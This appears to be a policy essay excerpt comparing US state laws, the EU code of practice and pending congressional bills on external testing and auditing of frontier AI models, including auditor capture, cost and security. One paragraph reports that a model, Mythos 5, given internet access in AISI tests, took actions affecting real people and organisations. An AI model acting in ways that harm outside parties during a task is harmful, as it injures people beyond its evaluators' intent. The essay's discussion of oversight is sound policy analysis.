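Ziosi explains that California's frontier AI law, SB 53, leaves developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and gives government bodies some power to verify their claims. Developers must disclose how much they use outside evaluators, but the law does not require them to hire any. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

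Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to have independent evaluators test models that could pose systemic risks. They can skip this testing if the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if they cannot find a qualified evaluator.

Congress has three serious bills before it, none of which is law. The table sets them beside the existing rules and Amodei's outline.

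| Rule or proposal | Who would test the model | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The developer, with outsiders if it chooses | Verify the developer's claims |
| EU code of practice | The developer and, with exceptions, outside evaluators | Review the developer's documents |
| Amodei's outline | Outside testers and evaluators inside companies | Block risky training |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Block dangerous models |
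| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Refuse approval for release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Block release and limit how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a system of surprise checks, because it would place public officials inside the companies to test models even before internal use. It would also prevent companies from choosing their own auditors. Its sponsors released an outline on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three, but point out that most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

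The MONITOR bill provides the clearest second decision before a model is released, while the FRONTIER bill sets no binding federal safety standards. Both rely on private organisations to test models, so the reliability of the tests depends heavily on who selects and pays those organisations. Hashim and colleagues compare the bills' provisions on who tests a model and who can stop it. These provisions do not include assignment of testers by lot, pooled fees or back-checks, but Congress could add all three without changing the structure of either bill.

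*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026) announced the first version of the bill in July. According to the FAI, a think tank that praised the bill, that version would have overridden new state laws on outside audits of frontier models. The revised version leaves stronger state laws in place. In September a coalition of advocacy groups, including ARI (2026), had urged the Senate to preserve the states' powers and make independent audits compulsory, because companies can limit voluntary access.

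### Security, cost and capture

Developers can fairly object that every outsider with access adds another way for secrets to leak. METR (2026) has disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it will be a more attractive target now that its staff know Anthropic's secrets.

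Tests can also do harm directly. AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model's actions affected real people and organisations. The four earlier incidents at Anthropic all happened in tests built by the same outside partner, and a configuration error had connected those tests to the internet.

These are good reasons to control how auditors work. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to some auditors, on the developer's premises and under strict confidentiality agreements. The model can stay on the developer's computers, and dangerous tests can run on a network with no outside connection. AISI no longer allows internet access by default in its cyber tests. Checking logs carries even less risk because nobody has to run the model.

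The cost looks manageable for the largest developers. Anthropic's planned investment with Accenture is at least $200 million a year from each company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces one critic's list of Anthropic's recent decisions, which includes $500 billion in deals for computing power. The $1 billion investment is 0.2 per cent of that, though the two sums may cover different periods. The cost would be harder for smaller developers to bear, so a threshold makes sense. An earlier federal draft applied only to developers with more than $50 million in gross revenue, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

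Skilled evaluators are harder to find than funding. Placing six at each of five developers would take 30 people, not counting anyone needed to repeat their work or give a second opinion. If lawmakers require all the safeguards at once, they may get many hurried audits. It would be better to start by placing evaluators inside the companies and back-checking a few important results.

Regulatory capture is the best-supported objection, because developers are helping to write the rules. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than FRONTIER and thought it might make stopping a dangerous release legally harder. Mowshowitz found it stronger than FRONTIER in some ways and weaker in others, but doubted that it was better than no law,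 given how much state law it would override. Amodei replies that Anthropic has often supported safety measures that cost it money, including SB 53.

Large developers might also welcome audits that their smaller rivals cannot afford, and a revenue threshold would limit that advantage. Auditors could become too friendly with the companies they audit, especially if they hope to work there. Keeping audits voluntary would not prevent this, since a developer has more influence over its auditor if it can end the arrangement. Government evaluators would not face this commercial pressure, but they too might later want a job at an AI company, so a cooling-off period should also apply to them.
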